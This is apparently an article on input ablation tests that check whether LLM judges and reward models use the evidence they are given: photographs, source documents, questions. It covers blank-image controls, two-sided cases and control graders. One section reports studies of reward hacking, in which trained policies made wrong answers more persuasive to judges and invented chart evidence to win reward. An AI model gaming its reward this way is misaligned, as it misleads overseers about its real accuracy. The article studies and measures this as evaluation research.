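# Input ablation tests for whether a grader uses the evidence it is given

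## What it means for a grader to use its evidence

Language models now do much of the grading of other models. Developers use them to score answers, images, code and the logs of software agents, both to compare systems and to supply the reward signal in training. Besides the output under review, a grader usually receives evidence that should determine the verdict, such as the photograph a question is about, the source of a summary, or a reference answer. An input ablation test checks whether the verdict depends on that evidence. The tester removes, replaces or alters the evidence, then has the grader score the same output again.

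*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A photograph shows a park bench, and the question asks for the name of the park. One answer explains that no name is visible. The other, longer answer gives a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench, though no such inscription is visible. Human annotators preferred the first answer, but a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), acting as judge, picked the second. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly answered that the picture does not reveal the name. If the judge graded the pair again without the photograph and still picked the invented name, the photograph would have made no difference to its choice. Such behaviour is common enough that the judges in the study lost at most a few points of accuracy without the images.

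A grader is any model that scores or ranks outputs. A judge is a language or vision-language model prompted to grade, which gives its verdict in words or as a score. A reward model is trained to output a number for a response, which developers often use as the training signal for another model. The response is the output being graded, and the evidence is the part of the grader's input, other than the response, that should determine the verdict. In a preference pair, the grader compares two responses, one of which is labeled "better", usually by human annotators. Accuracy on these pairs is the share on which the grader agrees with the label, and guessing gives 50%.

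Graders may use some kinds of evidence more than others. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's recall, the share of errors it found, rose by 0.322, and showing it the source document accounted for the entire gain. Reference answers can have less influence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that judges often ignore a reference answer when it is wrong. Ignoring it may well produce the right verdict, but that verdict is not based on the reference.

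### Why agreement with labels is not enough

People's preferences correlate with features a grader can see in the responses alone. Zou and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, without showing it the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning richer in explanation, facts and examples. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human preferences about answers to visual questions, people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs. A rule that always picks that answer would score the same without the images. The six judges that the researchers ran both with and without images scored between 56% and 67% with images. When the researchers resampled the benchmark so that the more informative answer was the worse one half the time, accuracy fell to around 55%. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), a paper on training a multimodal judge, lists fluency, length and formatting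 as other such shortcuts.

A grader can also reach the reference label by recalling what it learned in training, without using the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave judges 300 claims and replaced the relevant evidence with material written for other claims. A judge relying on that material would decline to decide. A judge with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 claims and matched the reference label on 27 of them, while one three times the size decided 21 and matched on 17. The judges probably recalled the answers from training, though some matches must be luck because there were so few possible verdicts. The smaller judge declined to decide the other 257 claims, so the material it was given still had a large effect on its decisions.

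*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that reward models' scores changed comparatively little when the question was deleted from the input, leaving only the worked solution. A solution can be coherent and complete while solving a different problem, and a reward model that barely uses the question will have trouble detecting this.

Kumar and colleagues write the suspect condition as a formula for images, and it carries over to any evidence. Let q be the question, r the response or pair of responses, e the evidence and s the score. The grader is insensitive to its evidence when

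p(s | q, r, e) ≈ p(s | q, r), while accuracy stays above chance.

The left side is the distribution of scores that the grader produces with the evidence in its input, and the right side is the distribution it produces from the same input without the evidence. Both are distributions because many graders return different scores on repeated runs. The noise floor is the share of cases whose verdict changes when the grader runs twice on identical input, and a difference no larger than that counts as no difference. A coin flip also satisfies the approximate equality, but nobody would rely on one, because an insensitive grader looks competent only when its accuracy is above chance.

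Testers often check the condition by measuring blind accuracy, which is how often the grader agrees with the labels when it doesn't see the evidence. The accuracy gap is accuracy with the evidence minus blind accuracy. An insensitive grader has a gap near zero, but a gap near zero does not prove insensitivity. For example, if the evidence corrects a grader's verdicts on ten pairs and makes its verdicts on ten others wrong, twenty verdicts have changed but the gap is zero.

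Graders do not generally ignore the images they are given. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) replaced images with blank ones and measured how well judges told correct answers from incorrect ones. The judges did worse at this in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

### Baselines that withhold part of the input

Researchers were withholding part of the input from models before models were used as graders. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) trained a model to answer questions about images, then trained a version that ignored the images. The full model reached 19.43% accuracy and the language-only version 17.15%, while people guessing without the images reached 7.86%. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a much larger dataset for visual question answering, reported 57.75% for its best model and 50.39% for that model's question-only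 counterpart. A model can answer "What color is the banana?" without the picture if the answer is nearly always "yellow". People gained far more from seeing the image, going from 40.81% accuracy without it to 83.30% with it.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question in the VQA dataset that begins "Do you see a" scored 87%. Where they could, they paired each question with two similar images that call for different answers, so that a model using only the question must get one wrong. The accuracy of the strongest existing model they tested fell from 60.36% on the old data to 54.22% on the new data.

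The same problem appeared in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Crowd workers had written SNLI's hypotheses, and they tended to write a contradiction by adding a negation and a neutral sentence by inventing a purpose or cause. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018).

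Partial-input baselines measure the dataset. In the procedure described in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), the researcher removes the same part of the input from the training and test examples, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. High accuracy means that the remaining input gives labels away. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the dataset is free of such clues. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model's input, the model correctly classified 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong, although a human reader can infer almost nothing about the answer from that noun.

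A model trained on a leaky dataset may still use the context, even though the data allow it not to. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a shallow or context-blind model already labelled correctly and changed the context, such as the premise, so that a different label became correct. A model trained on complete examples mostly followed the edits. It gave the new label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and in 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment.

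### Three separate questions

A single accuracy figure does not show separately whether the case needs the evidence, whether the verdict changes when the evidence changes, and whether that change is in the right direction.

Whether a grader needs the evidence depends on the case. It needs the photograph to grade the park question, because the invented name might have been real. It may not need the photograph to reject an answer that contradicts itself, so rejecting that answer both with and without the photograph is not a mistake.

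A shortcut in the data does not show that a grader uses it, so a test has to check whether the grader's verdict changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied judges that read the log of an agent's run and name the step that caused the failure. In 310 of 311 runs from one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is almost always right, whatever the reasoning says. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with no special training, scored only 58.8%. When the researchers added a stock sentence to every later step, so that the reasoning appeared to run to the end, just 1 of 536 previously correct verdicts from GPT-4.1 and two similar judges moved to the final step. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers filled the later steps with plausible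 reasoning about the task, even though the faulty step had not moved.

Direction also needs its own check because a judge can respond to the image and still always be wrong. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) describe a hypothetical judge that always reports the opposite of the truth. Its verdict changes whenever a change in the image alters the correct answer, so it gets a perfect score for using the image. They also prove that a judge can have any level of accuracy and still score zero for image use, so its leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee any minimum score.

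| Grader and cases | Does the case need the evidence? | Does the verdict change with it? | In the right direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that always picks the more detailed answer, on pairs where people do too | No | No | Nothing to assess; accuracy is perfect |
| The same judge on the park bench | Yes | No | Nothing to assess; the verdict is wrong |
| Inference model of Srikanth and Rudinger | No, the hypothesis often gives the original label away | Yes | Mostly |
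| Fine-tuned judges of Xu and Gao | Little of it; the point where reasoning stops gives the label away | Yes | No, the correct answer had not changed |
| Always-opposite judge of Khanbayov and Kurban | Yes | Yes | No |

Tests that change the evidence are called ablations. In a removal test, the grader judges the case again with the evidence deleted, blanked or masked. In a swap test, it judges the case with real evidence from a different case. In an edit test, the tester changes one decisive fact in the evidence so that the correct verdict changes. For the park bench, the tester would edit the photograph to show the claimed name on the bench, making the detailed answer correct. A judge that always prefers detail would then be right, and only a comparison with its verdict on the original photograph would reveal that it prefers detail regardless of the evidence.

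The verdict-change rate is the share of cases whose verdict differs between two versions of the input. Evidence dependence is how much the verdict changes because the evidence changed, on a stated set of cases. The set matters because the same judge can depend heavily on charts and hardly at all on photographs. The judge's age matters too. Of the nine judges that Khanbayov and Kurban audited, the newest, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, had the highest average score for following edits to the image. They also warn that a verdict may stay the same because the judge failed to see the edit, which is a different fault from ignoring the image.

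### Training against a grader that ignores its evidence

An insensitive grader does more damage as a source of reward than as a source of test scores. If its scores are the same with and without the evidence, a policy (the model in training) that learns from them is in effect learning from a grader without evidence. Zhou (2026) tested a similar case in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A policy answered school mathematics problems, and a judge given only the question and the answer decided which answers to reward. Over training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy, measured against solutions hidden from both models, stayed near 0.20. In a control run that instead rewarded matches with the true answer, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow.

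The wrong answers had become more persuasive to other judges as well. A panel of three models from different families accepted 55% of them, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer.

A policy has more room to exploit such a judge when more of its answers are wrong, so the danger is greatest on tasks the policy cannot yet do. If a is the policy's true accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then the pass rate exceeds true accuracy by (1 − a)f − am, which is at most 1 − a. Zhou's policy started at an accuracy of about 0.21, which left room for a gap of 0.79, and training produced a gap of 0.735. When the policy could write out its reasoning, accuracy before training was 0.84 and the gap reached only 0.086.

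With images, the policy can invent the evidence as well as the answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on questions about charts with a reward that checked only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy 1.1-fold. Some outputs supported a correct answer with visual details that the chart did not contain. Adding a check on visual evidence helped only when the checker was reliable. In their safety experiments, a keyword check led to more exploitation of the reward than a reward based on the answer alone. On charts, a vision-language judge that assessed the meaning of the claimed evidence reduced exploitation.

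## Choosing test cases that cannot be graded without the evidence

When a tester removes the evidence and accuracy barely falls, the cause may be the test cases rather than the grader. Suppose only 10 of 100 preference pairs require the photograph, and a grader gets all 100 right when it has the photograph. Without it, the grader still gets 90 right and guesses on the other 10, so it loses 5 points on average. A grader that ignores photographs but gets the same 90 right loses nothing. With only 100 pairs, a 5-point drop is hard to distinguish from no drop. If every pair required the photograph, the first grader would lose 50 points on average and the second would still lose nothing.

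*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* includes a case that a judge needs the evidence to grade. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system that had retrieved three passages answered that the passages did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gives a price range per square foot. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims to check against source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source (0.5 is chance) and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. If another grader showed no gap on those cases, the choice of cases would not explain the result.

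### Step 1: Screen out cases that a grader can judge blind

The tester gives each case to people or a strong model without the evidence, and drops the cases they get right. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, tested three models on all 1,604 questions without the case files, with instructions to abstain when unsure. It dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly.

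That rule suits open questions, which are hard to guess. On preference pairs, at least two of three graders guessing at random would be right half the time, so the rule would discard half of the pairs that need the evidence. If a pair were discarded only when all three graders were right with the responses in both orders, random guessing would remove one in 64 of those pairs.

Screening also biases the screening model's own results. The remaining pairs are ones it got wrong, so its blind accuracy on them will be low even if it was only guessing, and its accuracy gap will look too large. A tester should therefore screen with different models from the ones under test.

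Guessing distorts comparisons between benchmarks as well. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, divided a vision-language model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The ratio was 0.83 on one benchmark, BLINK, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of another, MathVerse. They then corrected for c, the accuracy expected from guessing:

(blind accuracy − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

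The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so BLINK depends on its images far more than the raw figure suggests. For preference pairs, c is 0.5.

Prompting a model without the evidence reveals only the cases it can already solve, but a grader trained on similar data may have learned the dataset's regularities. To look for such regularities, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every question. On VSI-Bench, which covers the layout of scenes in videos, training raised the score without the video from 24.7 to 42.7. Over half of the counting questions had the answer "2". On MMMU, which draws heavily on academic knowledge, training barely changed the score, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice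 questions without the image. It was mostly using stored knowledge, which prompting a model without the image does detect.

Reward models pick up such regularities too. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained and tested reward models on three preference datasets with the images removed. Accuracy was 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5%, compared with 87.1%, 100% and 87.0% with images. The second dataset's developers had made the worse answers by inserting errors into good ones, and the insertions often described things the question had not asked about. Balancing the lengths of the two answers lowered text-only accuracy only slightly.

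A text-only reward model can also sort cases, much as Zou and colleagues resampled pairs by which answer was more informative. Li, Wen and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on other datasets. The models' accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right.

Screening can change what a benchmark measures. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. For one fine-tuned video model, this widened the gap between its scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. The filters also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

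A case may also survive a blind screen because its label is wrong. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, had a model write questions about 540 images. Without the images, six open-weight models averaged about 1% to 9% accuracy. But human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the reference answers in the hardest set, which the model had written from the images alone. A tester should therefore also confirm that people or a strong model reach the label when given the evidence.

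*DR Pixel* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, uses a text-only solver to filter its questions. It keeps a question about a figure or table only if the solver fails after four rounds of searching the body text, and it keeps a question about the text only if the solver succeeds.

### Step 2: Check whether the response repeats the evidence

If a response quotes the decisive passage, the grader can still read that passage after the tester deletes the source. It can reject a conclusion that contradicts the quotation, although it cannot tell whether the quotation is accurate. Similarly, worked solutions often restate the problem, which may partly explain why *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* found that deleting the question changed reward models' scores little.

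A short quotation may be enough evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall achieved with the full source.

Searching the response for long runs of words from the evidence will catch quotations but miss paraphrases. A more thorough check is to write down the question the evidence should settle, then ask a model to answer it from the response alone. If the model can answer it, a removal test on that case will understate how much the grader uses the evidence.

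Other parts of the input may contain the same information as the evidence being removed. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) drew their cases from a guide to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. To make a question unanswerable, they removed the supporting passage and supplied ten others. None of the ten came from the same topic as the removed passage, so if section 5.7.3 held the answer, they also excluded section 5.7.11. The better response was then the one that declined to answer.

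### Step 3: Build two-sided cases

A two-sided case pairs the same two responses with two versions of the evidence, such as photographs of the park bench with and without the claimed name, so that the correct verdict reverses. Because the responses are identical both times, the grader cannot use them to work out which photograph it has.

Call the responses A and B, and suppose A is better with the first photograph and B with the second. A grader that ignores photographs in effect receives the same input twice. If it picks A both times, it is right with the first photograph and wrong with the second. If it picks B both times, it is wrong with the first and right with the second. It gets one verdict in two right on every case, so its accuracy is exactly 50%, however much it knows and whatever style it prefers. If its choices vary at random and it picks A with probability p regardless of the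 photograph, its expected accuracy is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

A stricter score counts only the cases on which both verdicts are right. A grader that always repeats its choice scores zero, and one that chooses at random, picking one of the two options with probability p each time, averages p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A grader with an ordinary accuracy of 75% may get both verdicts right on only half of the cases and repeat its choice on the rest.

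Ye and colleagues built such pairs for question answering. One plot shows eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is at (−1, −1) in one version and (6, −1) in the other, so the answer changes from −1 to 6. They also checked that captions written without knowledge of the question did not reveal the answer, and that simple classifiers could not tell the two versions apart. In other pairs, they changed the image but not the answer, to catch models that respond to any change.

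*NaturalBench* (2024) pairs each question with two images, as Goyal and colleagues did, and also asks two questions about each image. Models answered a question correctly for both images less often than they answered both questions correctly for an image, mainly because they tended to give a question the same answer regardless of the image.

The evidence can also be a user's request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles to each task, then four prompts that each make a different response the best choice. A reward model that ignores the prompt always ranks the same response first, so it scores 25% on picking the best of four and 50% on pairs. The best scores among 24 models were 49.27% on picking the best of four and 69.97% on pairs.

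If a grader can return ties, each tie must count as half right to keep the baseline for a model that ignores the prompt at 50%. Zhou and Li count ties as errors. One judge that rated each response separately scored 43.77% on their pairs, and the way they count ties probably explains much of the shortfall.

A grader can score near 50% even when it uses its evidence. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested reward models that score how well a generated image fits a prompt. They kept one image and varied the prompt, so a preference for attractive images could not help. Four widely used models scored between 57% and 66% on ordinary human preferences, but between 49% and 54% on two tests of spatial relations. The same models scored between 82% and 96% when the wrong prompt mentioned an extra object or attribute. They were evidently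 using both the image and the prompt but had difficulty with spatial relations.

### Step 4: Add control graders

A control grader follows a known procedure, so the tester can work out its expected score in advance. One control receives no evidence, and another applies a fixed rule to it.

| Control grader | Expected accuracy on two-sided cases | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the evidence | 50% | The order or format of the cases gives the label away |
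| Reads the evidence by a correct rule | 100% | Some labels are wrong, or the evidence does not settle the verdict |

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that an earlier version of their benchmark put the correct response first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" would have got a perfect score. A simple control would have caught this error. The team withdrew that version, and the new one includes results for rules such as picking the longer response. They also warn that a benchmark nothing can pass is equally useless, which is why a tester needs the rule-based reader as well.

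In *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), researchers built 1,920 test answers, some with a complete log and some with a log that had entries masked. For each answer, a grader had to decide separately whether it matched the reference and whether it was appropriate given the log. A correct value can match the reference even though the masked log no longer supports it. A rule-based program graded all 1,920 correctly, so the cases were gradable. A language-model judge graded 1,908 correctly.

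A tester can also use control responses. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, judges grade each case's own reference solution, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. In *AfterVibe* (2026), a grader that had passed correct code on every selected task passed code from a different task 1.4% of the time. It passed partial code 47% of the time, so its checks often failed to detect missing functions. For software agents, a judge that reads only the agent's final reply can serve as the control without evidence.

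### Evidence that cannot separate the candidates

Some comparisons cannot be decided because the evidence gives no basis for choosing between the responses. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for checking answers based on retrieved documents. One copy of a model writes the answer, a second splits it into claims and turns each claim into a question, and a third answers those questions from the documents alone. The third copy never sees the original answer, so it cannot simply agree with it. A mismatch between a claim and the new answer counts against the original answer.

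In September 2026, researchers ran the pipeline unmodified on two code-judging benchmarks. One was *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is built from pairs of candidates, one correct and one incorrect. When the candidates are programs, the correct one passes every unit test and the other fails at least one, and the judge must choose between them without running either.

The researchers argue that this kind of checking needs evidence that is independent of the response and differs between the candidates. Two answers that make different claims about a document lead to different questions, and so to different findings. Code comes with no such document. The problem statement is independent of the programs, but it is the same for both. The programs do differ, but they are the responses under review, so they aren't independent evidence.

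On CodeJudgeBench, the pipeline used the same questions for both solutions in 76.6% of comparisons. Its accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 73.4% when the researchers asked the same model directly which solution was better. The pipeline fell below 50% because it could return a tie, which is always wrong when exactly one solution is correct. Across the benchmarks, it returned ties in 78% to 95% of comparisons. In one setting its accuracy was 4.4%, compared with 43.7% for direct questioning. Easier problems and a larger judge did not help.

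The researchers then used a measurement from the pipeline's logs to withhold verdicts on comparisons the pipeline could not decide. Accuracy rose to 36.9% on the half that remained, which implies that the pipeline had been right on only about 5% of the half withheld. The logs record the pipeline's questions and findings, so a developer can see that two lists of questions are identical without knowing which program works. The check therefore needs no labels, and developers can run it on new, untested code.

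Withholding verdicts leaves half of the comparisons undecided without supplying the missing evidence, and accuracy on the rest is far below the 73.4% that the model reached on all of them when asked directly. Different questions do not guarantee independent evidence either, because the pipeline could take both the questions and the answers from the program under review. To settle the undecided comparisons, the grader would need outside evidence that distinguishes the programs, such as the results of running them.

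## Removing or blanking the evidence

In a removal test, the grader judges each case once with the evidence and once without it. The evidence may be a photograph, a document, a maths problem or the earlier turns of a conversation. The tester keeps everything else the same, including the response, the instructions, the order of the responses in a pair and the model's settings. Repeating the run with the evidence gives the noise floor. The tester computes the accuracy gap and the verdict-change rate, and counts refusals, ties and unreadable answers separately because they often become more common without the evidence.

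The accuracy gap cannot exceed the verdict-change rate. A verdict that stays the same is right in both runs or wrong in both, so only changed verdicts can affect accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban give this bound for judges that see images, and they use their blank-image results only for this purpose. If few verdicts change, the image cannot have added much accuracy. But many changed verdicts do not show that it did, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong can cancel out.

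The two runs should differ only in the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, both judges receive the same input, including a list of the kinds of defect to look for, but only one also receives the source, so better instructions cannot explain that judge's advantage. On HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up claims, both judges also receive the question or the conversation so far. Withholding the question along with the source would have made it impossible to tell which of the two the judge needed.

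### What to put in place of the evidence

The tester has to decide what the grader receives instead of the evidence, and every option changes something besides the information.

| Replacement | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Removes all the information | The input has a different format, and the grader may refuse or imagine the evidence |
| Grey, white or black image | The input still contains an image | The grader may treat the blank as the real picture |
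| Random noise | The tester can vary the strength | The input looks like nothing in ordinary use |
| Placeholder sentence | The grader knows that something is missing | The instructions change along with the evidence |
| Mask over the decisive region, or deletion of the decisive sentences | The rest of the input stays natural | The surroundings may still give the answer away |

Leaving the image out removes its content, but it also means the input no longer includes an image, which can matter by itself. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that whether a vision-language model refuses a request depends partly on whether the request comes with an image. The study used a blank image as a control, as well as a prompt that mentions an image when there is none. A blank image also works as a control in a removal test, because it removes the content while the judge still receives an image.

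A black picture still carries information. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, and also allowed the answer "unknown". Given an all-black picture, four of the seven answered "no" to every question, which is correct because the picture contains no objects. A judge may likewise reject every claim when given a black picture, so a change in its verdicts would not show that it had checked the claims against the original photograph.

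Two of the models responded very differently to noise than to blacking out. With three quarters of the picture blacked out, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose "unknown" for 9% of questions and answered 74% correctly. With 75% noise, it chose "unknown" for 78% and answered 13% correctly. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B fell similarly, from 80% to 15%. The comparison is not exact, because the blacked-out picture keeps one quarter intact while noise covers everything. Still, neither model ever chose "unknown" when the picture was entirely black, so abstention did not simply increase with the amount of information removed.

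Masking part of the evidence tests whether the grader uses that part. Lan and colleagues took POPE pictures that contained the object being asked about and blacked out only the object's pixels. Qwen3-VL-32B still reported the object in 90% of cases, compared with 96% for the original pictures. When they blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, the figure fell to 74%. InternVL3-8B reported the object in 97% of cases with the original pictures, 80% with the object's pixels blacked out, and 57% with the rectangle blacked out. Blacking out the exact pixels leaves a silhouette, which may identify the object. A rectangle hides the silhouette, but the rest of the scene can still suggest the answer, as a baseball field suggests a glove.

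Removing only part of a picture can understate how much a model uses it. The language model receives the picture as image tokens, and deleting a random 75% of them lowered accuracy by only about 3% for two of the models. The remaining quarter was evidently enough for most of these questions.

A placeholder such as "no document was supplied" is also a new instruction, so its wording may itself affect the judge. To measure the effect of wording alone, *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) kept the image fixed and deleted only the paragraph telling the judge to ignore it. A tester can avoid much of this problem by using the same instruction with and without the document, such as "use the source document if there is one".

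No replacement is neutral, so a tester should try at least two and give more weight to a result that holds under both. For images, a sensible pair is no image and a plain grey one. A report should also state exactly what "without the image" means. *Seeing without Looking* used a black picture for its "no image" condition because some of the models require an image.

### How much judges lose without the image

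Zou and colleagues left the image out of the judge's input and defined an image reliance score:

image reliance score = accuracy(question, image, responses) − accuracy(question, responses).

This is the accuracy gap for images, measured on MLLM-as-a-Judge and on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark aimed at cases that strong models find hard. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

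| Judge | Score, MLLM-as-a-Judge | Score, VL-RewardBench | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With image | VL-RewardBench, without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.20 | 65.46 | 66.45 | 57.92 | 61.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.98 | 2.54 | 64.94 | 66.92 | 53.71 | 56.25 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 2.82 | 4.02 | 62.46 | 65.28 | 55.44 | 59.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.89 | 2.13 | 53.32 | 56.21 | 42.63 | 44.76 |
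| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −1.01 | 2.52 | 59.96 | 58.95 | 46.31 | 48.83 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −0.13 | 1.88 | 65.48 | 65.35 | 54.13 | 56.01 |

To explain the small scores, the researchers separated the pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer from those where they had not. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second. The researchers measure informativeness bias by this difference, which is 59 points. The two accuracies average 55.8%, which is why GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance when the benchmark contained equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Length explains part of the bias. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, the bias fell to between 26 and 46 points for the four judges they tested.

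Every judge had a higher image reliance score on the pairs where the more informative answer was the worse one. In those pairs, the text alone favors the wrong answer, and a judge can use the image to correct for that. Without the image, judges' measured bias toward informative answers rose by up to 18.6 points.

These two results mean that an overall score near zero can hide larger changes. Suppose removing the image raised GPT-4o's bias by 10 points. The more informative answer is the better one in 68% of pairs, so an overall loss of 0.99 points would combine a 2.2-point gain on those pairs with a 7.8-point loss on the others. At least 4% of verdicts would have changed, four times the overall loss.

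Zou and colleagues describe the judges as "nearly blind to images", but their overall scores don't support a claim that strong. Khanbayov and Kurban object that the score needs human labels and compares two accuracy totals instead of tracking individual verdicts. They also argue that it doesn't separate a judge's response to a missing image from its response to the image's content. In their own audit, the proprietary judges changed more verdicts when given a blank image than when given an unrelated one. The judges in the table gain little accuracy from images on these two benchmarks, but the table does not show how many of their verdicts depend on the image.

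### A repair that makes the judge check the image first

Zou and colleagues also propose a judging procedure called BIRCH. The judge first compares each response with the image and corrects or removes whatever the image does not support. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" because the exact model cannot be identified. It then merges the corrected responses into one reference text, called the anchor, and compares the original responses with it.

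A simpler method is to have the judge answer the question and use its own answer as the reference. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on the pairs where the more informative answer was worse, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs. The judge began rejecting true details because its own shorter answer did not mention them. BIRCH keeps such details by building its anchor from the responses. It raised the two accuracies to 45.3% and 90.1%, and overall accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.45% to 75.78%.

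Across eight judges and two benchmarks, BIRCH added between 2.6 and 9.8 points. The gains were smallest for judges with weak vision, which write poorer anchors, and for one judge that already had little bias. In a timing test on one judge, each case took 7.47 seconds with BIRCH and 3.87 without it. Much of the bias also remains. With BIRCH, GPT-4o still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where the more informative answer was worse. To confirm that the gain comes from the image, a tester could run BIRCH without the image and see whether the gain disappears.

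### Newer judges

The judges in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* covers 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tests 11 of them with blank images. The blank images usually made judges worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, as the first section described.

The measure behind that result is useful in removal tests because it separates the ability to tell answers apart from a general readiness to reject them:

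d′ = z(share of incorrect answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected).

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of incorrect answers and 20% of correct ones when it has the image, but 95% of both when the image is blank. If four fifths of the answers in the test are incorrect, blanking the image lowers the judge's accuracy only from 80% to 77%. But d′ falls from 1.68 to 0, because the judge can no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

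*VisionQ* (2026) also found that judges depend on images. Its judges compare the outputs of computer vision methods on a stated criterion, and the strongest reached 68.6% agreement with experts, against 32.2% by chance. When the criterion was faithfulness to a reference image, restoring the withheld reference raised agreement by 4.9 to 9.8 points for four of the five larger judges. Withholding one image at a time shows which image a judge depends on.

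These results do not establish that newer judges use images more than older ones, because the cases also differ. Both newer studies test judgments of specific visual properties, while general preferences between two answers often depend on features of the text. Running old and new judges on the same pairs would show whether the judges or the cases explain the difference in results.

### Deleting the passages a fact-checker cites

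When the evidence is a document, a tester can remove only the sentences the grader cites. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a numbered list of sentences. They asked the models to label the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" and to cite the sentences that justified the label. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. The correct label for every claim was originally "supported" or "refuted", so a model relying on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

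Let a₀ be accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ the share of claims still given the original correct label after round r. With four rounds, the three scores are:

- immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀
- end-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀
- ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

Higher is better for all three measures. A high end-state retention means, despite the name, that little of the accuracy remains. The table gives the results in percent on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia.

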